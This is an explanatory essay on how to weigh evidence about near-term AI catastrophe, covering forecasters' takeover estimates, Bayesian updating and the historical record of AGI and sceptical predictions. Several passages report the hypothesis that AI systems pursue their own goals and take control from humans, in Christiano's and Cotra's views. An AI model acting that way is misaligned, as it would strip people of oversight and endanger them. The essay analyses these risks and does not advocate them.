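# How to weigh the evidence for and against near-term AI catastrophe

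## What exactly is being claimed, and how does evidence bear on it?

Near-term AI catastrophe is the possibility that, within about five years, AI systems cause the deaths of at least a tenth of humanity, or more than 800 million people. The worry predates today's systems. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set it out in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute stated it most bluntly in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It became front-page news in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, wrote on X that the people building AI sincerely think it could kill everyone before the decade ends. Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, backed him and put the chance that AI wipes out humanity in the next decade above 10%, according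 to Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*.

Less than two weeks later, The Irish Times reported in *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) that an Anthropic researcher had forecast a more than 10% chance of everyone dying by 2030. Neither man had written that in the posts that started the story, since Coxon gave a date but no probability and Hubinger's probability was for a period running to about 2036.

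Mistakes like this are easy to make because the key terms are loosely defined. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that matches skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work, but forecasters define it differently, and many now forecast "superintelligence" instead, meaning systems far better than any human. A catastrophe kills at least 10% of humanity, and extinction kills everyone. A person's P(doom) is their stated probability that AI will cause extinction or a comparable disaster, which is hard to interpret without knowing which disaster they mean and by when. The Irish Times also reported a study of 89 superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts) and other experts. They gave a 2.1% chance that AI kills at least a tenth of the population by the end of the century and a 0.38% chance that it causes extinction by then, so the choice of definition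 changed their answer more than fivefold.

### Four claims that can fail separately

The case for near-term catastrophe joins four claims:

1. **Timing.** AGI arrives within about five years.
2. **Conduct.** Such systems act harmfully, or people use them to do harm.
3. **Route.** Some chain of physical or social steps leads from those acts to deaths on a large scale.
4. **Severity.** The deaths reach a tenth of humanity, or all of it.

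The probability that all four claims are true is the product of their probabilities, provided that each is judged on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. Someone who gives every claim 50% ends up at about 6%. The assumption matters because the claims are related. An AI system that outthinks its makers would be harder to correct when it misbehaves and better at finding a route to catastrophe. A sceptic who multiplies four low probabilities as if the claims were independent will therefore get an answer that is too small. A proponent who argues well for the timing claim and then goes straight to extinction has left out the other three. The timing claim isn't strictly necessary, since a weaker system in the hands of a malicious person might be enough, but most of the alarm of late 2026 depends on it.

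Sceptics seldom dispute all four claims, and they often disagree about which is false. The investor and author Ramez Naam disputes the timing. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he uses OpenAI's and Google's data on their own staff's work to argue that the tasks AI can handle in real research are much shorter than the popular charts imply. The computer scientist Cal Newport goes further. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he denies that Anthropic and OpenAI can build superintelligence at all. If either is right, the first step of the near-term case fails. But neither argument shows that AGI would be safe if somebody built it.

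Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who lectures at Stanford, takes nearly the opposite view. He has argued that something like AGI may already exist, yet in an interview with Mounk, *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, he put the risk that AI wipes out humanity on a par with the risk that aliens land tomorrow. He thinks the timing claim may well be true but the severity claim is science fiction, so no amount of evidence about the speed of AI progress could settle his disagreement with the proponents.

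*No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), a commentary in the Los Angeles Times, argues that the AI systems behind the year's hacking incidents had not escaped human control, and that their handlers had encouraged the behaviour and then stopped watching. This is evidence against the half of the conduct claim about AI systems turning on people of their own accord, but not against the half about harm that people do with AI. The columnist advises readers to worry about the people.

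The same column draws on Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, whose objection concerns route and severity. He calls predictions of AI-driven extinction "prophecies" because each depends on untestable assumptions about how events would kill everyone. He and his colleagues studied nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate manipulation of the climate, and concluded that an actor would have to overcome significant constraints to cause extinction with any of them, though they could not rule it out. Extinction is the hardest outcome to bring about, so predictions of it are the easiest for a sceptic to attack. Arguing that some people would survive a pandemic is a good reply to Coxon, but it doesn't address the concern that one person in ten could die.

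A missed date is evidence about timing, though it is the most common reason for dismissing the whole subject. Suppose a person gives AGI within five years a 60% chance, and gives catastrophe a 10% chance if AGI arrives, so their overall figure is 6%. After two years of slow progress, they halve the 60%, and the overall figure falls to 3%. The 10% doesn't change, because a delay alone isn't evidence about how AGI would behave or how many people it could kill. The reason for the delay might be. If AGI is late because AI systems do badly outside tidy tests, the same weakness would hamper an attack in the physical world, so the route claim loses support too. But that inference needs evidence about why the date was missed, not just that it was.

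### Where people stood in November 2026

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that people who argue about "timelines" have different events in mind. He distinguishes the time until an AI system has some particular capability, the time until a point of no return (after which human decisions no longer change the outcome), the time until AI systems are visibly in charge, and the time until everyone is dead. The forecasts of late 2026 refer to events across that whole range.

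The forecasts of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, concern capability. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which beats top human experts at virtually all tasks and so exceeds most definitions of AGI, will arrive before 2028. Their forecasts had shifted sharply since August, when Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had barely moved. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, then gave the Superhuman AI Researcher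 a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasts changed mainly because of a November report by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, which estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical pace, largely because of AI itself.

Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he speaks for himself. In lectures that November, which Christiano (2026) published in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he called the risk of an AI takeover within three years "high". By takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals control what happens on Earth, and that a person who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen against the US military. When Patel (2026) pressed him for a figure in *Paul Christiano*, he said that the risk over the next year looked "more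 like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly more than 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. He also put the chance of superintelligence within a year at perhaps one in three if nobody slows down. If a takeover requires superintelligence, his full-speed figures imply a chance well over 30% that superintelligence built in such a rush would lead to one.

Takeover and catastrophe are different events. Christiano thinks it "reasonably likely" that many people would die during a takeover or soon after, so he allows for a takeover that kills few. He is also unsure about timing. In September, he wrote in his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the full automation of AI research could easily take anywhere from several months to several years.

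Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its report and writes in her own name. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that if the acceleration feeds on itself, a "naive" extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. According to Mother Jones, she expects that AI systems at the far end of such a feedback loop could "very easily overpower human civilization in a conflict". The magazine's reporter adds that even people who fear AI takeover usually think the danger is a few years away, and that predicting takeover within months remains an outlier view.

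The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, reports much less alarming forecasts. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median forecast for the year was 2050, and the superforecasters' was 2047. The definition is demanding because AI must outdo a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Apart from any disagreement about technology, these dates are later than the proponents' partly because a panel may take years to agree that AGI has arrived, and partly because the institute surveyed its experts in April and May, half a year before METR's report. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed forecasts from five kinds of expert and found that every group had moved its estimates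 earlier in recent years. It judged none of them especially reliable, so together they neither establish nor rule out AGI before 2030.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI companies, accepts more of the proponents' case than his reputation suggests. *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 10 September 2026) allows that superintelligent machines will presumably come eventually. Marcus does not believe that machines are trying to take over the world now or will be soon. His main complaint is that even if they were, someone would still have to explain how motive and superintelligence would lead to human extinction, and he says he has never seen a proponent do this with any sophistication. He therefore disputes the claim about machines' conduct in the near term and the claim about severity at any date.

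In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) defends what he calls "responsible AI scepticism". A responsible sceptic accepts that AI is improving fast and that machines could in principle do whatever human minds do, but doubts that AI research will soon automate itself, produce superintelligence and transform the world within a few years. Williams concedes that none of the reasons for this doubt is decisive. At most, he thinks, they show that proponents of this forecast are wrong about speed and scale. He therefore wants collective decisions to give heavy weight to the chance that the proponents are right, a conclusion many of them would accept.

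### How evidence moves a probability

Anyone who wants to choose between a forecast of 10% risk next year and one of AGI in 2050 needs a starting estimate and a rule for revising it. The usual starting point is a base rate, the frequency with which something has happened in comparable past cases. Those cases are called the reference class, and most of the argument is over which class to use. Current warnings could be compared with past forecasts of AGI, past predictions of the end of the world, or the arrival of earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity. Each class gives a different number and bears on a different claim. Past AGI forecasts, for example, provide a base rate for timing but not for severity. Christiano holds that no reference class can settle whether takeover is a 10% event or a 50% event, and that any figure is subjective opinion. That may be so, but then an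 estimate of 1% is subjective opinion too.

To update the starting probability on a piece of evidence, one writes it as odds and multiplies by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

> odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

A claim with a prior probability of 10% has odds of 1 to 9. If new evidence is three times as probable when the claim is true as when it is false, the odds become 3 to 9, and the probability rises to 3 ÷ (3 + 9), or 25%. Counting cases gives the same result. Of 100 such claims, 10 are true and 90 are false. If the evidence appears for 60% of the true claims and 20% of the false ones, it appears for 6 true claims and 18 false ones, and 6 out of 24 is 25%. Evidence that favours a claim three to one can therefore leave it probably false, but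 a rise from 10% to 25% matters a great deal if the claim is about mass death.

Evidence supports a claim to the extent that it is more likely if the claim is true than if it is false, and vivid evidence is often weak by this measure. One example is the fear that Anthropic's staff express. Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher whom The Irish Times interviewed, suspects that for some people such talk is partly marketing. Marcus thinks many of them sincerely believe it but doubts that they know much about the world beyond their technical field. If he is right, engineers would be frightened whether or not AI could kill a billion people, so their fear has a likelihood ratio near 1 for severity. The ratio could be higher for timing, because they see unreleased systems that outsiders do not.

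Several warnings also count for less when they rely on the same evidence. The AI Futures Project, Christiano and Cotra all cite the METR report. Cotra thanks Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments on her post, and Mother Jones notes that she and Christiano are married. Suppose a reader starts at 10% and treats the three warnings as independent, each with a likelihood ratio of 3. The odds rise from 1 to 9 to 27 to 9, or 75%. If all three warnings only repeat the one report, the odds should rise to just 3 to 9, or 25%. The report also has weaknesses. Anthropic redacted the evidence that mattered most, and OpenAI found only a small increase in the rate of progress when it used a similar measure on its own models.

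The same arithmetic shows how much credibility proponents should lose if 2027 passes quietly. Suppose Christiano puts the chance of a takeover within the year at 10% and a sceptic puts it at 0.1%. Christiano then gives a year without a takeover a 90% chance and the sceptic gives it 99.9%, so a reader who began evenly split between them should move only to about 47% for Christiano. thezvi, in *AI #194*, likens this to the credibility that the forecaster Nate Silver would have lost had Hillary Clinton won in 2016, when he gave Donald Trump a real chance and others put Clinton at 99%. The AI Futures Project, which calls a Superhuman AI Researcher likely in 2027, would lose more credibility if none appeared. If "likely" means 70% and a rival says 10%, a miss is three times as probable on the rival's view, and the evenly split reader should drop to 25% for the Project. However, the Project's forecast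 assumes that nobody deliberately slows development, so a serious pause by the companies in 2027 would leave it untested.

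## How accurate have predictions of human-level AI been?

Researchers have been predicting when human-level AI will arrive since the 1950s. It had not arrived by any of the predicted dates that have now passed, unless one accepts a definition as generous as Jerry Kaplan's, and many people consider this reason enough to ignore current predictions. The failures are real, but the usual account of them relies on half a dozen quotations, some of which are vaguer or narrower than the popular versions. We would also see an unbroken run of failures right up to the day human-level AI arrived, because any forecast of an earlier date would be wrong.

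### The famous misses

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, said in a 1957 talk that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion and would write music that critics accepted as having aesthetic value. IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline. In the same talk Simon said that "in a visible future" machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind, but he gave no date for this, so it can't be checked against a deadline.

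Critics more often quote a line from 1960, when Simon wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Machines were still far from that in 1980. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down the original versions of many of these forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, thinks it's unclear whether Simon meant human-level AI, because he went on to say that people would keep an edge in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. But Simon was writing about comparative advantage, which depends on relative cost, so people could keep an edge in some jobs even if machines could do all of them. Even if he meant something narrower than human-level AI, the forecast was wrong, because computers in 1980 couldn't do most office work either.

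I. J. Good, a mathematician and codebreaker, hedged his predictions more, but they were also wrong. In 1959 he guessed that, if a really useful artificial brain was built within a century at all, it would take 20 years, give or take a factor of one and a half, or between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he predicted that machines would set off explosive growth in science in 1978, and in 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent" machine around 1994, give or take ten years. These dates were 20, 16 and 24 years away when he gave them, so by his own estimates the goal was no closer in 1970 than in 1959.

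Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, said in 1961, when he was 33, that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence". He died in 2016, but because he said only "may", the prediction can't be proved false. In 1967 he made a firmer one, writing that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 or 30 years, that prediction had failed by the late 1990s.

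Minsky probably did not make the most extravagant forecast attributed to him. In November 1970, Life magazine published an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a robot at Stanford. It quoted Minsky as saying that in three to eight years there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being", able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and tell a joke. According to the histories that Muehlhauser consulted, Minsky vehemently denied the quotation as soon as it appeared, wrote a long rebuttal, and later called the words "made up". The article also misspelled the robot's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald". Bert Raphael, a researcher who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that it described demonstrations that never took place.

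Minsky may still not have been cautious in 1970. He later claimed to have shared McCarthy's view that an intelligent system would take "from four to four hundred years", but Muehlhauser found no record of him endorsing it before 1981. Even so, a disputed quotation from an unreliable reporter is poor evidence of what the field believed. So is the article's report that unnamed colleagues thought Minsky's timetable wishful and asked for 15 years.

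More recent misses are easier to document, though one of the best known concerns radiology rather than AGI. In November 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he said it might take ten. Five years later hospitals were still short of radiologists, and the ten years run out in November 2026 with the profession intact. Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. He had treated one task as the whole job. Radiologists also perform procedures and talk to patients and other doctors, so software that reads some scans very well doesn't replace them. Inferring the arrival of AGI from a test score risks the same mistake on a larger scale.

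Elon Musk has missed more often. In April 2019, he told investors that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road the next year, but there were none in 2020. In April 2024, he said that AI smarter than the smartest human would probably arrive in 2025, or within two years. At Davos 21 months later, in January 2026, he said that it might come by the end of 2026 and no later than 2027, which moved his outer limit back by about 20 months.

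In March 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within twelve. In September, human programmers were still writing much of the world's code. Amodei said in October that the prediction had come true inside Anthropic and at some of the companies it works with. His original statement wasn't limited to those companies, so it was wrong about the software industry, though much closer than Simon's prediction. Even if it had been right, it would have been weak evidence about AGI, because typing is a small part of what programmers do. A system can write 90% of the code while people still decide what to build and check whether it works.

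### Ninety-five dates in one collection

Quotations can show that some people were badly wrong, but measuring how often forecasters are wrong, and whether experts do better than anyone else, requires a set of forecasts that weren't chosen for being wrong. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the best-known attempt to do this. It uses 257 predictions about AI that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had collected from the literature for the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Of these, 95 gave a date for roughly human-level AI.

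The forecasts came in many forms, so Armstrong reduced each to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, or the year given for a 50% likelihood. If someone predicted only superintelligence, or only something slightly below human level, he used that date unchanged. This involves a good deal of judgement. AI Impacts, a research project that studies AI forecasts, points out that predictions of "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" could be recorded as 50 years apart, though the people making them probably mean much the same thing.

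The predicted dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years between experts were common. Armstrong and Sotala found that the most common prediction was 16 to 25 years ahead, which accounted for 21 of the 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of the 33 non-expert ones (39%). They suggest that such a date suits predictors, who get credit for working on something important but are unlikely to be proved wrong in mid-career. Expert predictions, non-expert predictions and the 15 predictions that had already failed all looked almost identical. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that there is no sign of expertise in this field. Research on expert judgement would lead one to expect this, because experts do well when they make similar judgements repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right, and nobody forecasting AGI has had that feedback.

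The paper calls the cluster weak evidence that experts prefer that distance, and two-thirds of them chose a different one. The paper also tested the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death, and the data did not support it. Only 12 of the 55 predictions that could be checked fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains a more serious flaw in the comparison with failed predictions. Predictions of a near date fail sooner than predictions of a distant one, so the failures aren't a fair sample of past predictions. Suppose that three people in 1990 predict AGI in 10, 20 and 30 years, and three more people do the same in 2010. By 2015, only the forecasts for 2000 and 2010 have failed. Those two were made an average of 15 years ahead, compared with 20 for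 all six, even though people made the same kinds of predictions in both years. If the failures match the whole set, as Armstrong and Sotala found, the newer forecasts must differ from the older ones. The match therefore can't show that today's forecasters are repeating their predecessors' mistakes.

AI Impacts compared old and new forecasts and found that those made before and after 2000 put human-level AI about equally far in the future. The exception was a group of six forecasts from before 1980, which all put it less than the median of 30 years away. That would happen by chance less than 2% of the time, so the early public forecasts seem to have been unusually optimistic.

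But six is a small number, and the collection has other problems. In AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, the 95 entries shrink to 65 without duplicates, survey results entered as one person's view, repeated forecasts by the same individual and entries that weren't about general AI. Muehlhauser then sorted the 65 by origin. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Together these make up about 70% of the total. A search through other social networks might have found quite different forecasts, so Muehlhauser draws no strong conclusions from patterns in the data. Armstrong and Sotala's recommendation to put much wider error bars on any single date still holds.

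### What the rest of the field expected

Experts have not always said that AGI is twenty years away. Muehlhauser found one period, from 1956 to about 1973, in which some leading researchers expected human-level AI within a couple of decades. He had started with the common view that the field had gone through repeated waves of hype and that today's projections were therefore likely to be too optimistic. After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because they remembered how the early forecasts had turned out. MIRI's collection contains only three individual forecasts published between 1971 and 1992.

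The second boom, in the early 1980s, was mostly about "expert systems", programs that imitated a specialist's decisions in one narrow field. Companies spent billions of dollars on them, and many were disappointed, but Muehlhauser thinks that few people saw them as a step towards human-level AI. Researchers coined the term "AI winter" in 1984, near the height of the boom, to warn colleagues what would happen if they promised too much. The disappointment was a business failure, so sceptics are wrong to count it as a second failed prediction of AGI.

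Even in the first period, predictions varied more than the quotations suggest. In a 1972 survey, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field estimated when computers would reach adult human intelligence. Some 27% said within 20 years, 32% said between 20 and 50 years, and 42% said more than 50. The first group's prediction had failed by 1992 and the second's by 2022, but the third and largest group's has not failed. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, also thought in the early 1960s that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came.

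No comparable survey followed for more than thirty years. The largest series today is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which AI Impacts has run four times. It asks researchers who have published at leading conferences and journals when they expect "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, the year by which they give it a 50% chance has changed as follows:

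| Survey taken in | 50% chance by | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

Over eight years, the predicted date for AGI moved from 2061 to 2042. If AGI had stayed the same distance away, as it did for Good, the date would have moved to 2069. Most of the change came in the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The shift to an earlier date is the opposite of the pattern critics describe, in which researchers keep having to push their dates back.

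This doesn't show that the later dates are right. None of them has arrived, so their accuracy can't be checked yet, and the forecasters of 2024 may have overreacted to a run of impressive products. The participants also changed. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues) reports that the 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents from six publication venues, compared with 738 from two venues the year before. The results also depend on judgement calls in the analysis, because AI Impacts must fit a curve to each person's few answers and then combine the curves (Adamczewski 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*).

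More worryingly, the forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. When the 2024 survey asked about the automation of all occupations, the 50% date was 2098, 56 years later than the date for high-level machine intelligence. Yet a machine that did every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every job. The researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in a RAND report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, that the date for full automation had already fallen from 2164 to 2116 within a year in the 2023 survey. The dates for both questions have moved earlier, but answers this far apart can't both be good estimates of when AI will be able to do human work.

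The survey is also a standard source for P(doom). In 2024, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5% a year earlier. If respondents' predicted dates shift by decades with the wording of a question, there is reason to be wary of treating their 10% as a measurement.

### Whose forecasts get heard

Famous failed forecasts are a biased sample of all forecasts. They come only from people who chose to forecast publicly. AI Impacts found that public statements gave dates about a decade earlier than surveys of similar people did, as we would expect if people with exciting views are more eager to share them. A forecast must also be short enough to have failed already and striking enough for people to remember. Hedged forecasts are less likely to be quoted as examples of AI hype. For example, the psychologist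 and computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider wrote in 1960 that people might work in partnership with computers for 15 years before machines could think alone, but that the 15 might be "10 or 500".

People who think AGI is close have more reason to work on it, so a survey of AGI researchers partly measures the beliefs that drew them to the subject. Among the predictions from 2000 onwards that AI Impacts examined, the median date given by AGI researchers was 18 years earlier than that of other AI researchers. AI Impacts' *AI Timelines* estimates that this kind of selection makes experts' predictions decades too early. That may be right, but specialists might also give earlier dates because they know more, and we can't use these predictions to tell which explanation is correct until AGI arrives or many more of the predicted dates pass.

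Company executives have more direct reasons to name an early date. It helps them raise money and recruit staff, and it encourages customers to buy now. Musk was selling cars when he promised robotaxis, and Amodei was selling a coding assistant when he predicted the automation of coding. Academics also have an incentive to exaggerate. Patrick Winston, who ran MIT's AI laboratory, admitted in 1982 that when funding was scarce the field had become "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". Companies can also have reasons to avoid naming an early date, because announcing a dangerous technology for next year invites regulation and lawsuits.

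A motive to exaggerate makes a forecast less informative, but not necessarily false. One remedy is to rely on people with no stake in the outcome, and Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting bodies be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. But independent forecasters can lack information that insiders have. According to the paper reporting it, the 2024 survey probably underrepresents staff at the leading AI companies, who publish less than they used to. These staff have the strongest incentives to exaggerate, but they have also seen the unreleased systems. A reader can partly get around this problem by asking insiders for results that outsiders can check, instead of predicted dates.

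### What a missed date changes

Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that AGI arrives by the end of 2026, a 30% chance that it arrives in the following decade, and a 50% chance that it comes later or never. The year ends without AGI. The 20% is gone, and the remaining 80% has to be scaled up to 100%:

> AGI in 2027–2036: 30 ÷ 80 = 37.5%
>
> AGI later or never: 50 ÷ 80 = 62.5%

So the forecaster should now think AGI in the next decade is more likely than before, at 37.5% rather than 30%, even though AGI hasn't arrived. This is consistent, because the forecaster's chance of AGI by the end of 2036 has fallen from 50% (20% plus 30%) to 37.5%. The original forecast also wasn't wrong in any simple sense, since it gave an 80% chance that AGI would not have arrived by now.

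That calculation assumes that the forecaster's method was sound. A reader who doubts this must also weigh the forecaster against a rival, as with Christiano and the sceptic. Suppose the rival gave AGI a 2% chance by the end of 2026, 10% in the following decade and 88% later or never, and the reader trusted the two equally. The forecaster gave an 80% chance that AGI would not arrive by the end of 2026, and the rival gave 98%, so the miss should lower the reader's trust in the forecaster only from 50% to 45%. The reader's estimate of the chance of AGI in the following decade rises from 20% to about 22%.

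The result is very different with a more confident forecaster. Suppose the figures had been 80% by the end of 2026, 15% in the next decade and 5% later or never. If 2026 ends without AGI, the forecaster's figures imply a 75% chance of AGI in the next decade (15 ÷ 20). But the reader's trust in the forecaster should also fall from 50% to 17%, which leaves the reader's probability of AGI in the next decade at only about 21%. Proponents who simply move the date after a miss fail to account for this loss of trust.

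Sceptics can make the opposite mistake, treating a missed date as a reason in itself to think AGI is less likely in the decade ahead. When a date passes without AGI, the probability a reader had given to that date is spread over the remaining possibilities, so their probability for the next decade rises a little. A miss does make AGI by 2036 less likely than before, but a reader who also lowers their probability of AGI between 2027 and 2036 must have learned something else, such as the reason for the delay.

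Forecasters can sometimes reasonably say every year that AGI might arrive the next year. AI Impacts points out that some reasonable views of the future look the same after time has passed, and a person who gives AGI a 5% chance each year can reasonably repeat that figure for a decade. Repeatedly saying that AGI will "probably" arrive the next year is harder to defend. If "probably" means 60%, three misses in a row had only a 6% chance, compared with 86% under a forecast of 5% each year. A reader who began evenly split between the two forecasters' methods should now give the 60% forecaster's method about a 7% chance of being right.

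We can test a method in this way without waiting for AGI, because forecasters also make predictions about benchmarks and products that can be checked within months. When Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, examined forecasts of how AI would develop in 2025, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as people who expected it later. Their disagreement about when AGI will arrive evidently didn't come from a difference in skill at predicting the year ahead.

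## Have sceptics and professional forecasters done better?

Sceptics make predictions too, although theirs are often harder to score. A claim that machines will never do a certain thing could be proved wrong any day, but there is no date on which it can be proved right, unlike a prediction that AGI will arrive by 2030. We can still check sceptics' more specific claims, and several contests have asked cautious and bullish forecasters the same questions before anyone knew the answers.

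### What machines would never do

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was the first prominent sceptic. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation, he argued that AI researchers were mistaking a few early successes for the start of steady progress. Their programs followed explicit rules, but Dreyfus thought that people rely in everyday life on know-how that can't be written down as rules. He was much closer to the truth about the next few decades than Simon or Minsky. Programs built on hand-written rules never acquired common sense, and the systems that eventually outperformed them learn from examples.

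Dreyfus was less reliable on what machines couldn't do. He made fun of the chess programs of 1965, and two years later a newer one, MacHack, beat him, though he protested that he had only described the programs that existed when he wrote. His 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do* argued that understanding ordinary language takes a body and a human way of life. A reader who trusted him then would have done well for about forty years, but today's chatbots, without a body or a human way of life, translate well and can usually tell which meaning of an ambiguous sentence the writer intended.

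More recent sceptics have often been wrong within months. In January 2022, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said on a podcast that no model trained only on text, not even a "GPT-5000", would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. OpenAI's GPT-4 could answer such questions by March 2023. That month, Noam Chomsky and two colleagues suggested in the New York Times that a chatbot might well misread "John is too stubborn to talk to" as meaning that John won't talk to anyone. Readers tried the sentence on ChatGPT, which explained it correctly.

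ChatGPT scored a D on one of the economist Bryan Caplan's midterm exams, so in January 2023 he bet money that no AI would get As on at least five of six of his exams before 2029. Two months later, GPT-4 got an A on the same midterm. Caplan's excellent record in public bets on other subjects evidently didn't help him predict AI progress.

Gary Marcus's *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, published in March 2022, is harder to score. Less than four months later, Google's Minerva model raised the best score on MATH, a set of mathematics contest problems, from 7% to 50%. If the title meant that progress was about to stall, it was wrong. Marcus maintains that he was writing about reliability, and his record on that is better. In December 2022 he predicted that GPT-4, then unreleased, would still make things up fluently, reason unreliably and fall short of AGI. He was right on all three counts, and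 language models still make things up.

The sceptical predictions that held were mostly about reliability, or about how slowly products and professions change, as with doubts about Musk's robotaxis and Hinton's prediction about radiologists. Those that failed tended to name something specific that a language model couldn't do. Williams excludes such claims from what he calls responsible scepticism, along with confident predictions that deep learning is about to hit a wall. But the list of failed sceptical predictions has the same defect as the list of Simon's and Minsky's failures, because people remember these predictions for how quickly they failed.

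### Forecasting contests

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts that avoid this problem. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. They gave probabilities for the whole range of possible scores and competed for $5,000 per benchmark.

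For 2022, the forecasters predicted 12.7% on the MATH benchmark, and the result was 50.3%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in subjects from law to physics, they predicted 57.1% and the result was 67.5%. They came much closer on video recognition, with a forecast of 73.0% and a result of 75.3%. Progress was slower than they expected only on the fourth benchmark, which measures whether a vision system can resist images altered to fool it. They predicted 70.4%, and the best system scored 66.6%.

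Google published the 50.3% on the day of the deadline, so one day's delay would have made the forecasters look far better. They may also not have tried very hard, since prizes averaged about $20 per question. However, Steinhardt had paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record and an interest in AI. Samotsvety gave only about a one-in-four chance that the MATH score would be above 50.3% by 2026, four years after the deadline.

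The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals, the ranges that should contain the right answer nine times out of ten. This overconfidence is common among people with all kinds of views about AI. In late 2024, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked readers of his website for 90% intervals on 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. One was about the share of human contestants the best AI system would beat in a major programming contest. Carlini (2025) pointed out in *AI forecasting retrospective* that at most half of the answers to that question can be right, because so many of the intervals don't overlap. A well-calibrated group would have nine-tenths right, and anyone could have guaranteed a correct answer by giving a range from 0% to 100%. Carlini found the same overconfidence across the questions, both in those who expect AGI soon and in those who think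 language models are a fad.

By June 2023, the best AI scores had reached 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) ranked the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus first, slightly ahead of his own forecasts. AI experts from another tournament came third, that tournament's superforecasters fourth, and Hypermind's forecasters last. Steinhardt was judging his own forecasts alongside the others. The tournament with the experts and superforecasters had not asked about 2023, so he had to judge both groups by whether their forecasts for 2024 still looked plausible.

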